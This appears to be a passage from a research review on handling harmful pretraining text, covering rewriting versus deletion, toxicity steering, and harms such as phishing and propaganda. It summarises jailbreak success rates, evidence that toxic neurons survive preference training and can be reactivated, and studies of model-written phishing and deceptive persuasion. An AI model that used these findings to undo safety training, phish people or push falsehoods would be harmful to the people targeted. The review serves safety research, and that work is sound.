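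This formula scores polite hostility higher than explanation. In an invented example, one version of a hateful post makes the same claim in mild words, with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9. Another explains why people make the claim and why it is false, with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.6. The first scores 0.925 and the second 0.75, so HSPD would pick the first. An explanation will usually be less similar to the post because it adds material that wasn't there.

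In one published example, a post that used a slur to say that Jews are in charge became "the Jews have taken control". The slur is gone, but the writer still endorses the conspiracy theory. In another, a wish to stab a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly".

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older models on 640 rewritten texts. They gave each model the openings of hateful or biased statements, had it write 25 short continuations of each, and counted how often Detoxify rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. They also gave the models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

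| Model | Toxic continuations before | After | MMLU accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |

The untreated GPT2-XL scored 54% for toxicity. The paper's summary gives 42% as the starting point, but that figure is the result of competing methods. Toxicity also fell to between 15% and 19% on a separate set of openings that included remarks about disability, a topic the rewritten texts weren't chosen to cover.

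Several things could have produced these large reductions. Detoxify was used both to select the rewrites and to grade the results. None of the comparison models was trained on 640 ordinary harmless texts, so some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning on any polite text. Rewriting the posts with a prompt alone, without the hateful model, already lowered the rate to 25% for LLaMA2-7B, 19% for OPT-6.7B and 18% for Falcon-7B. The treated models also wrote less varied text.

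The toxicity score misses some continuations that agree with a harmful claim without using insults. For example, one opening claims that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. After the treatment, LLaMA2-7B added "that's how I see it" in one continuation, and OPT-6.7B added "don't pretend otherwise" in another. One continuation by GPT2-XL did add some distance from the claim with the words "according to this perspective".

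In the sum over voices, polite rewriting changes how a hostile author talks, whereas an explanatory frame makes a hostile author less likely. Polite rewriting may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to stop slurs, but it could make propaganda more harmful, because readers may take a politely worded falsehood more seriously, and both readers and filters may fail to notice it. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to make harmful statements look safe.

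### Newer tests

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) rewrite only part of a harmful text. They keep an unsafe opening and have a model write a safe 128-token continuation. The model being trained reads the opening but trains only on what follows, much as with masking in SLUNG. A judge model compares the original continuation, the rewritten one and the trained model's own attempts, and training favors the best.

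This addresses a weakness of rewriting whole pages, which gives the model no practice at steering away from harmful text written by someone else. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, safety improved by 18.5% relative to ordinary training when the researchers continued pretraining an existing model, and by 14.4% when they trained from scratch. These gains come from rewriting and reinforcement learning together. The researchers had to fine-tune their rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it would otherwise refuse to rewrite unsafe text.

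Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting and deletion directly in *Beyond Safe Data* and got the opposite result from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 135 million parameters on text about invented drugs and their effects. They counted it as harmless to say what a drug does, even if it causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. They counted it as harmful to start from heart failure and name a drug that causes it, because that would help a poisoner. They trained one model without the harmful sentences and another on rewritten versions that described the outcome as dangerous.

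When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, the attack success rate was 43.0% if harmful web text had been rewritten and 30.6% if it had been deleted. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%, respectively. Deletion left a lot of risk because the models could work backward from the harmless sentences. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought the success rate close to zero in both tests, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

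The results may differ because the studies test different kinds of harm. In the invented world, the dangerous part is a fact, and attaching a warning to a fact doesn't remove it. Maini and colleagues used requests that cover a much wider range of behavior, and for many of them a refusal or a change of tone is enough to pass. Li and colleagues also used tiny models trained on fixed templates instead of real web pages, so their result is a reason for caution about rewriting dangerous facts but doesn't settle how well rewriting works in general.

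None of these studies repeats the *Safety Pretraining* comparison in a larger model. In June 2026, Li and colleagues described the 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining* as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, and their stronger attacks succeeded against it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* from November 2026, Beam's developers still rely on deleting harmful text and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

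## Does a model need to see harmful text in order to avoid it?

In the *Safety Pretraining* comparison, the model trained only on the safest pages had the highest attack success rate, 43.8%. One possible reason is that a model can't avoid something it can't recognize. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this is true of toxic language. People often say toxic things because they don't know how many ways there are to be toxic, and a model that has seen very little abuse may do so for the same reason.

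### What filtering takes away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had already found a drawback to deleting toxic text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on two large text collections, C4 and the Pile, after removing documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. They measured how often the models continued prompts with toxic text. To measure how well the models detected such text, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of offensive and harmless statements, then tested it on new ones.

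| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in toxic generation | Change in toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic part of C4 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Most toxic part of the Pile | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic part of C4 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

A quality filter removed over half of C4 and improved detection, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the loss in detection from toxicity filtering. With the strictest toxicity filter on C4, most of the loss came from two test sets that people had written to be difficult for classifiers. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the harder one, and by less than 2 points on the two other test sets.

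Filtering halved toxic generation with a fairly small loss in detection. This seems to contradict the *Safety Pretraining* result, but the two studies tested different things. A model may write few insults because it has read few, whereas to refuse to help with a scam, it needs some understanding of what is wrong with the request.

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers keep toxic text for detection and reduce toxic output by other means. Li and colleagues tested the stronger claim that keeping this text also makes those other means work better.

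### Steering along a direction

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A model has a linear representation of toxicity if that point moves in one consistent direction as the text becomes more toxic. A linear probe tests for such a direction.

Inference-time intervention steers selected parts of a model. Li and colleagues pushed the activity of 30 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, away from toxicity without changing the model's weights.

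Steering has side effects when directions overlap. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with slang. Pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from slang. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect would be 3 units.

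To test whether rare features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks on sequences from three simple generators, which produced 12 patterns in total. The networks had only four dimensions to represent these patterns, and among any 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. When one generator supplied little of the data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, toxicity could be badly entangled in a model trained on filtered text, in which case steering away from it would damage other abilities.

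### Adding 4chan to the training data

In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained each version twice.

The models became better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan data rose. Linear probes on the attention heads were on average about 1 percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan data than with none. The average gain was small, but more heads had high accuracy, and those are the most useful for steering.

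The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general language ability.

| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
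| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

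Without steering, toxicity on ToxiGen rose as the share of 4chan text in the training data grew from 0 to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached about 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on C4. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, and don't present 10% as a general rule.

Weak steering gives the clearest support for adding toxic text. It made the 4chan model much less toxic than the C4-only model, with almost no damage to either model. The weakly steered 4chan model also did better than a C4-only model trained on texts labeled as toxic or non-toxic, a method similar to conditional training. The labeled model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73.

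The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4-only model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, so steering may work unusually well on ToxiGen prompts.

Strong steering also increased the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model, but by only 0.28 in the C4-only model. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, we would expect the same steering to increase its loss less. The same setting may have steered that model more strongly, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny networks, so their explanation for the OLMo results remains a hypothesis.

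The result for preference training may matter more in practice, because developers use this method widely and it changes the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the version used here, trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. DPO reduced toxicity far more in the 4chan model than in the C4-only model, at almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on ordinary example answers, by contrast, brought the two models to nearly the same toxicity on ToxiGen, 37.6 and 39.3.

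Training on toxic text did little to protect the models against jailbreaks. Automatically tuned attacks succeeded on 82% of 200 harmful requests against the 4chan model and 80% against the C4-only model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 38.5% and 46%, but the remaining gap between the models is small enough to be chance.

### What preference training leaves in place

Li and colleagues took part of their inspiration from a study of what preference training does inside a network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Many of its layers contain thousands of small units called neurons, and each such layer adds the following sum to the model's internal activity $x$:

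$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the current activity, and $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds. The function $\sigma$ keeps large positive inputs nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones to almost zero. The researchers found neurons whose $v_i$ makes swear words and insults more likely.

Preference training lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. It changed the weights very little, including those of the toxic neurons, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the neurons' input $x$ so that they responded less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10, toxicity returned to 0.458 and the model wrote as fluently as before.

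Suppose that $k_i \cdot x$ was 2 before training, which gives a response of about 1.95. If training shifts $x$ so that the product falls to 0.2, the response drops to about 0.12. Multiplying the key by 10 restores the product to 2 and the response to 1.95, which shows that the insult $v_i$ promotes was still available after training.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of the fall in toxicity after preference training. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they set the toxic neurons to their activity after training and left everything else as it was before. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, including greater activity in some that push away from toxicity. But the $v_i$ vectors again hardly changed,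 which supports the earlier finding that preference training leaves the means of producing toxic text in place.

This is one way a network's propensity can change without a loss of capability. The 4chan recipe is also risky, because anyone with the weights can leave out the steering and get a model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. As with SLUNG, the model's better recognition of toxic text could also help them steer toward it, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

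### Would larger models benefit?

The C4-only models were probably trained on a fair amount of abusive text, since Mendu and colleagues rated 2.1% of C4 as toxic. The experiment compares models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on a lot, so it can't show what happens to a model trained on none.

What a model learns from its data may depend on how many times something appears, not on what share of the data it makes up. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. A good linear representation of a kind of fact tended to form once the two names in each fact had appeared together often enough, regardless of the stage of training. The threshold averaged about 4,000 joint appearances in OLMo 1B, 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and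 1,000 in OLMo 7B.

If toxicity works similarly, a model trained on trillions of tokens could learn to represent it well even when toxic text is a tiny share of the data. Adding 10% more would then bring the full increase in toxicity for little of the benefit. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that linear probes detected toxic comments with over 91% accuracy in all four of their models, none of which had received extra toxic text for the purpose. However, Merullo and colleagues tested only facts, and toxicity is a much broader and vaguer concept than a fact such as a country's capital.

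It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the toxicity itself. 4chan also differs from C4 in its slang, short posts and arguments, and Li and colleagues didn't train a model on a harmless forum for comparison. Harmless Reddit text didn't improve recognition in the SLUNG experiment, so toxicity probably matters. But nobody has shown that a different source of abuse would work best at the same share of the training data or have as large an effect.

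Developers can also reduce toxicity during pretraining. Like SLUNG, the method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) works on individual tokens. It estimates which ones contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This made models up to 10 times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to 3 times less toxic than methods such as DPO.

The argument for keeping harmful text may also apply only to some harms. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate that exposure helps a model avoid toxicity and other propensities that don't require precise knowledge, but not harms that depend on technical facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviors.

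### Could explanations do the same job?

If a model needs a good representation of toxicity, a developer would prefer to give it text that explains abuse, which should raise untreated toxicity less than 4chan text does. Sam and colleagues found some evidence that this could work. With ordinary decoding, their base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The models that also read rewrites and refusals were safer, even in the versions trained without the tagged harmful pages. But the refusals may account for much of the gain, and starting the explanations earlier improved the probes only slightly.

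A model may also learn to recognize a subject from the text around it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical content filtered out could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as ordinary models, and that the gap shrank as the models grew. But medical text is probably easier to recognize than abuse, because it has a distinctive vocabulary, while a veiled insult may contain only common words.

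Rewriting that only cleans up the language seems less promising. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this kind of rewriting on a small training corpus where 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences clearly reduced the model's bias, while deleting the same number of harmless ones did not reduce it as much. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning reduced bias only a little. The paper suggests that the rewriting model may have added biases. The rewrites may also have kept the original stereotypes in politer words, as with the posts that HSPD detoxified. The experiment measured bias without any later steering, so it didn't test whether the rewrites made the models easier to correct.

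Explanations that quote abuse are the better candidate for teaching a model to represent it. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature responds to hateful speech even in articles that condemn it, so a model can plausibly build part of its representation of abuse from quotations. The joint appearances that Merullo and colleagues counted also don't depend on whether a text endorses what it mentions. An explanation without the abusive wording would give the model much less to learn from.

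Researchers could settle the question by repeating the 4chan experiment with two more kinds of training text: explanations that quote the posts and explanations that only describe them. They would then steer every model until its loss had risen by the same amount and compare the remaining toxicity. If the models trained on explanations that quote the posts matched those trained on the raw posts, developers could get the same benefit with less toxicity before steering.

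## For which harms is the generated text itself the damage?

A text is a harmful artifact if it would do its damage even without teaching its reader anything new. The abusive language measured in the 4chan experiment fits this definition, because it can hurt people who learn nothing from it. Instructions for making a poison don't, since they do harm only if somebody learns from them.

"Nothing new" here means no new knowledge that a reader could use to do harm, since even a threat informs its recipient that the sender may attack. One way to apply the test is to imagine the same reader receiving the same text twice. The second copy of a threat can be as frightening as the first, but a second copy of a recipe adds nothing for someone who understood the first.

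With threats and hate speech, the text itself is clearly the damage. Someone who has heard a slur a hundred times learns nothing from hearing it again, but it can still humiliate them. The same is true of sexual text about minors. Text about a real child harms that child when it circulates. If the child is invented, the harm is less direct but still comes from how people use the text, for example to make abuse seem normal to a real child.

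Scam messages and defamation (false claims that damage someone's reputation) work by making readers believe something untrue. The readers gain no ability to harm anyone, so these texts also count as artifacts. Defamation is unusual because a model can produce it without having read any. If a user asks about a little-known accountant, a model may guess at a plausible biography and invent a fraud conviction, which no treatment of harmful training text would prevent.

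Propaganda is harder to classify. Some of it works by repetition, since people tend to judge a claim truer after seeing it several times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this "illusory truth effect" by posting one message repeatedly. A reader learns nothing from the tenth post but may believe the claim more. Other propaganda persuades with facts, or apparent facts, that are new to the reader. This kind is still an artifact, because the damage lies in what readers come to believe and not in a skill they acquire. But the harm depends more on the content than it does with a threat.

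### Doing things by saying them

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued that to say something is to do something. Someone who says "I bet you ten dollars" thereby makes a bet. Austin called such acts illocutionary and their effects on the audience perlocutionary. Threatening someone is an illocutionary act, and frightening them is a perlocutionary effect.

In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Rae Langton discusses a man who says "Shoot her!" to another man. He may be giving an order, advice or a suggestion, or he may be joking. Perhaps it can only be an order if he has authority over the other man. An utterance's force depends on the speaker and the setting, so a threat in a training corpus does not threaten anyone. Reframing therefore only has to prevent the model from making new threats.

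Langton and others apply Austin's idea to hate speech. In their view, some hate speech is itself an act of subordination, in addition to any subordination it causes later. For example, a "whites only" sign that an official put up in the segregated American South may have encouraged prejudice, but it also excluded people directly by making it a rule that they couldn't enter.

A common objection is that most hateful speakers have no such authority. The official could exclude people, but a stranger who shouts at a woman on a bus that she doesn't belong there has no such power. Langton replies that listeners can give a speaker authority by letting a remark pass, as the other passengers may do when they look away. But passengers who stay silent out of fear have hardly accepted the speaker's authority. McGowan (2022) also looks beyond speech acts to the norms of conversation, where a remark can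 change what others feel free to say even if the speaker has no special standing.

Another objection comes from debates about law. If all speech is action, then calling hate speech an act doesn't distinguish it from other speech. The case for restricting it would have to rest on its effects, specifically how much harm it does.

It is also unclear whether a language model can threaten or subordinate anyone, since it has no social standing and may have no intentions. The artifact test doesn't depend on the answer, because a model-written threat can frighten its recipient as much as any other. A person who sends one has also made a threat in the ordinary sense.

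### Why ordinary knowledge is usually enough

Most artifacts are made of common parts. A model can learn these parts from innocent text and from warnings, as with the message to Mom, so deleting every scam message would leave most of the necessary knowledge in place. A model that has never read sexual text about minors might still produce some by combining sexual text about adults with ordinary text about children.

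An artifact also doesn't have to be exact. Thousands of different wordings could work as a scam, and a sender can try many of them. Errors matter more in a technical procedure. If a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole procedure right only 12% of the time.

We should therefore expect reframing to reduce unprompted production of artifacts more than production on request. The Bayes argument supports this, since a fluent model and a good recognizer together make a generator. Models trained on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching also support it, because they still wrote insecure code. But none of the experiments described so far trained a model on fraud warnings alone and then asked it for a scam, so this remains an inference.

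Making a model less likely to write harmful text unasked helps most when the text can do harm without anyone requesting it. A chatbot's unprompted insults hurt customers, so making those insults rarer prevents harm. Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, almost always start with someone who wants to send them, so a model that never writes one unasked would prevent very little phishing.

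A Russian-linked site shows that a determined user needs little special material to generate propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from a few partisan sites. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles accidentally included the model's notes about its instructions, such as instructions to be cynical about NATO and the US government or to favor Republicans. This is the reverse of reframing, because the operators added a hostile stance to ordinary news stories.

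After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before, and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible. Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, but the operators seem to have used the model to produce more text and draw on a wider choice of sources, without making each article more convincing.

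### What does a model add to phishing?

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison of personalized phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A web search on employees' email addresses found public information about roughly half of them. For most of this half, open models running on the researchers' own hardware summarized the information and wrote a personalized email. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100, with five minutes for research and two for writing each email. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message written by a person.

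The table shows how many recipients clicked the link. The last three columns cover only people with public information, grouped by how much the models found.

| Email | Overall | Little information | Medium | Much information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by a model | 10.0% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Generic, by a model | 3.7% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Generic, by a person | 4.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
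| Personalized by a person | 24.2% | – | – | – |

Czybik and colleagues report that personalization by a model nearly tripled the click rate. This overstates the effect of personalization, because most people who got generic emails had no public information available about them, and such people clicked less. Among people with public information, the click rate averaged about 10.4% for the model's personalized emails and 6.8% for its generic one, a ratio of about 1.5. This ratio is also uncertain, because only about 100 people in each of the three groups were sent the model's generic email.

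Fluent style doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the generic email written by a model did no better than the generic one written by a person. The two emails used different cover stories, though, so the comparison didn't isolate style. Personal facts helped, but the human writer had access to the same kind of information and got far more clicks. The models may have used the information badly. When they found a lot about someone, their emails repeated fewer of the details and matched the person's profile less closely.

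The models' clearest advantage was their low cost. The human expert needed seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The models needed 45 seconds and less than 3 cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. A criminal who can send thousands of emails may not mind that each one is less convincing than an expert's.

The model that wrote the emails had only 14 billion parameters. Small models had struggled with the task at first, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent people and write phishing emails to match, then fine-tuned the small model on these examples. Anyone with a model's weights could do the same, however the developer had handled the scam messages in its pretraining data.

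Other models have matched human experts at phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 54% for both fully automated personalised emails and emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails used as a control. With so few people in each group, the test could have missed a sizeable difference between model and expert.

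Personal details make a phishing email more convincing only when they fit the recipient. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had GPT-4o write phishing emails from the answers, and told the workers that the emails were simulated. When the model was given only the workplace, the workers said they would open the link 32% of the time. This rose to 43% when it was also given their name, duties, a coworker and a shared project. But a wrong detail could make an email unconvincing, such as a request to bring lesson plans sent to a worker who doesn't write any. Stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" also made workers suspicious. The workers were answering a survey, so the results don't show how many would have clicked in a real inbox.

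### What makes a model persuasive?

In political persuasion, the advantage seems to come from how much information a conversation contains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with models that argued for a political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or offer facts and evidence. The facts instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

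Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The contrast with phishing makes sense, because a personal detail can make a request look routine but doesn't give someone a reason to support a tax policy. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also tested instructing models to use facts and found that the effect differed between models.

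The factual claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested the role of volume directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000, the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

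The researchers then limited the models to roughly human length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The models now did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

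Length alone doesn't make text persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which models tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the models had to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments. It remained large when the models gave facts without being told to persuade, and also when their replies were about half as long.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) allowed models to lie and told them to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models substantially raised or lowered participants' belief, depending on the instruction. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

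These findings suggest that rewriting or deleting propaganda would do little to make a model less persuasive on request. The models argued from general knowledge of politics, science and history, which developers want to keep, and made up some of their other claims. Refusals and accuracy rules change what a model does with that knowledge, but a propagandist who controls the model can remove an accuracy rule. The experiments also don't measure how often models resort to manipulation, which is what reframing is most likely to change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out this gap in earlier studies of persuasion.

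Survey experiments probably overstate the danger of persuasive text in everyday life. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the debater study five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. People have little reason to sit through such conversations unless a researcher pays them, and a model's ability to write propaganda matters less if few people engage with it.

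### Which remedy reaches which harm?

The table sorts harms by where the damage lies. The entries on remedies are mostly inferences from the experiments described so far, because nobody has tested reframing on each harm separately.

| Harm | Where the damage lies | What reframing can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate speech | Stance and artifact | Make unprompted abuse rarer | Refusals, preference training or steering |
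| Threats | Artifact | Make unprompted threats rarer | Refusals |
| Defamation | Artifact | Little, because models can invent false claims | Training for accuracy, checks on claims about real people |
| Sexual text about minors | Artifact | Little against requests | Deletion, refusals, filters on output |
| Phishing and simple scams | Artifact | Little, because someone nearly always asks for them | Refusals, monitoring for misuse |
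| Propaganda | Stance and artifact | Make unprompted endorsement rarer | Refusals, accuracy rules |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Stance | Make encouragement rarer | Training as a supportive assistant |
| Methods of self-harm | Know-how | Little if the rewrite keeps the details | Deletion of the details, refusals |
| Malware | Artifact and know-how | Remove ready-made code | Deletion of technical details, refusals |
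| Large-scale fraud | Artifact and know-how | Little against requests | Refusals, monitoring, action against payments and websites |
| Weapons instructions | Know-how | Little if the rewrite keeps the steps | Deletion of the steps, refusals |

Self-harm appears twice because a single web page can contain both kinds of danger. A post telling a desperate reader that nobody would miss them does damage through its stance, even if it mentions no method. Rewriting it to explain why people in crisis believe such things could teach a model to respond better. But if the post also describes a method, a compassionate rewrite that keeps the description is still dangerous. Guidelines for reporting on suicide likewise warn journalists against both glamorizing a death and describing how it happened.

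Malware harms people who never read it, which makes it an artifact. Unlike an insult, it has to work on a particular system, and writing it can take exact knowledge of that system's flaws. Rewriting it as an explanation for defenders removes code that an unskilled person could have run. But an explanation precise enough to help someone repair the flaw may also let a skilled reader or a capable model recreate the attack. A vaguer explanation would be safer but less useful to defenders.

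Scams range from a single text message to organized crime. Even ordinary phishing often needs a working website that collects passwords, and *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that much earlier research looked only at the messages. Romance-baiting scams combine weeks of affectionate conversation with a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested the conversation in a seven-day study whose participants didn't know that one of their chat partners was a model. They trusted the model more than the human operators, and 46% did a task it requested, compared with 18% for the humans.

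Deleting technical and financial details from training data might make it harder for a newcomer to build the rest of such an operation, but it would do little against a gang that already has the platform and the bank accounts. These gangs now rely on trafficked or coerced workers to keep dozens of conversations going at once. A model could do that work with little more than the ability to chat warmly and follow instructions.

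## Why would technical know-how survive rewriting?

A report of a threat frightens nobody, so rewriting can remove most of what makes a threat harmful. Know-how is different, because a procedure works equally well whether the writer recommends it or condemns it. A bread recipe can stand in for something dangerous:

> Mix 500 grams of flour, 350 grams of water, 10 grams of salt and 5 grams of dried yeast. Knead for 10 minutes and let the dough rise for 90 minutes. Shape it, let it rise for another 45 minutes, and bake it at 230 degrees Celsius for 35 minutes.

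Suppose a developer considers home baking dangerous and has a model rewrite the page as a warning:

> Nobody should bake bread at home, because many families have lost whole Sundays to it. People who do it mix 500 grams of flour with 350 grams of water, 10 grams of salt and 5 grams of dried yeast, and knead the dough for 10 minutes. They wait 90 minutes, shape it, wait another 45 minutes, and bake it at 230 degrees Celsius for 35 minutes.

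The warning reverses the recipe's stance, but it keeps all four quantities, the kneading time, both rising times, the oven temperature, the baking time, and the order of the steps. A reader who ignores the disapproval can bake the same loaf. A model that trains on the warning still learns to predict "350 grams of water" and "230 degrees", so it could plausibly give those numbers to someone who asks how to bake.

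Explaining why a technical procedure is dangerous often involves explaining what makes it work, so a more thorough warning might even make the instructions more useful. For example, if someone warning against baking bread adds that loaves often turn out dense because people skip the second rise, a beginner learns to avoid a common mistake.

Having the model leave out some of the numbers may not help the developer much. Suppose a beginner would have to choose each missing number from five plausible values, only one of which works. With all nine numbers missing, there are $5^9$ combinations, or about 2 million. With two missing, there are only 25, which a patient beginner could try in a month. An experienced baker who could narrow each of those two numbers to two values would need at most four loaves. Real bread tolerates more error than this, and many technical procedures tolerate less, but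 leaving out a few details is weak protection against someone who knows the field.

### Keep the detail or drop it?

The prompts that Maini and colleagues used to rewrite web pages contain competing instructions. One includes instructions to "retain as much knowledge as possible" and not to eliminate any ideas, but also to use discretion to filter out harmful content, because the text is for young students. While refining the prompts, the researchers asked GPT-4o how to change them so that the rewrites would omit less.

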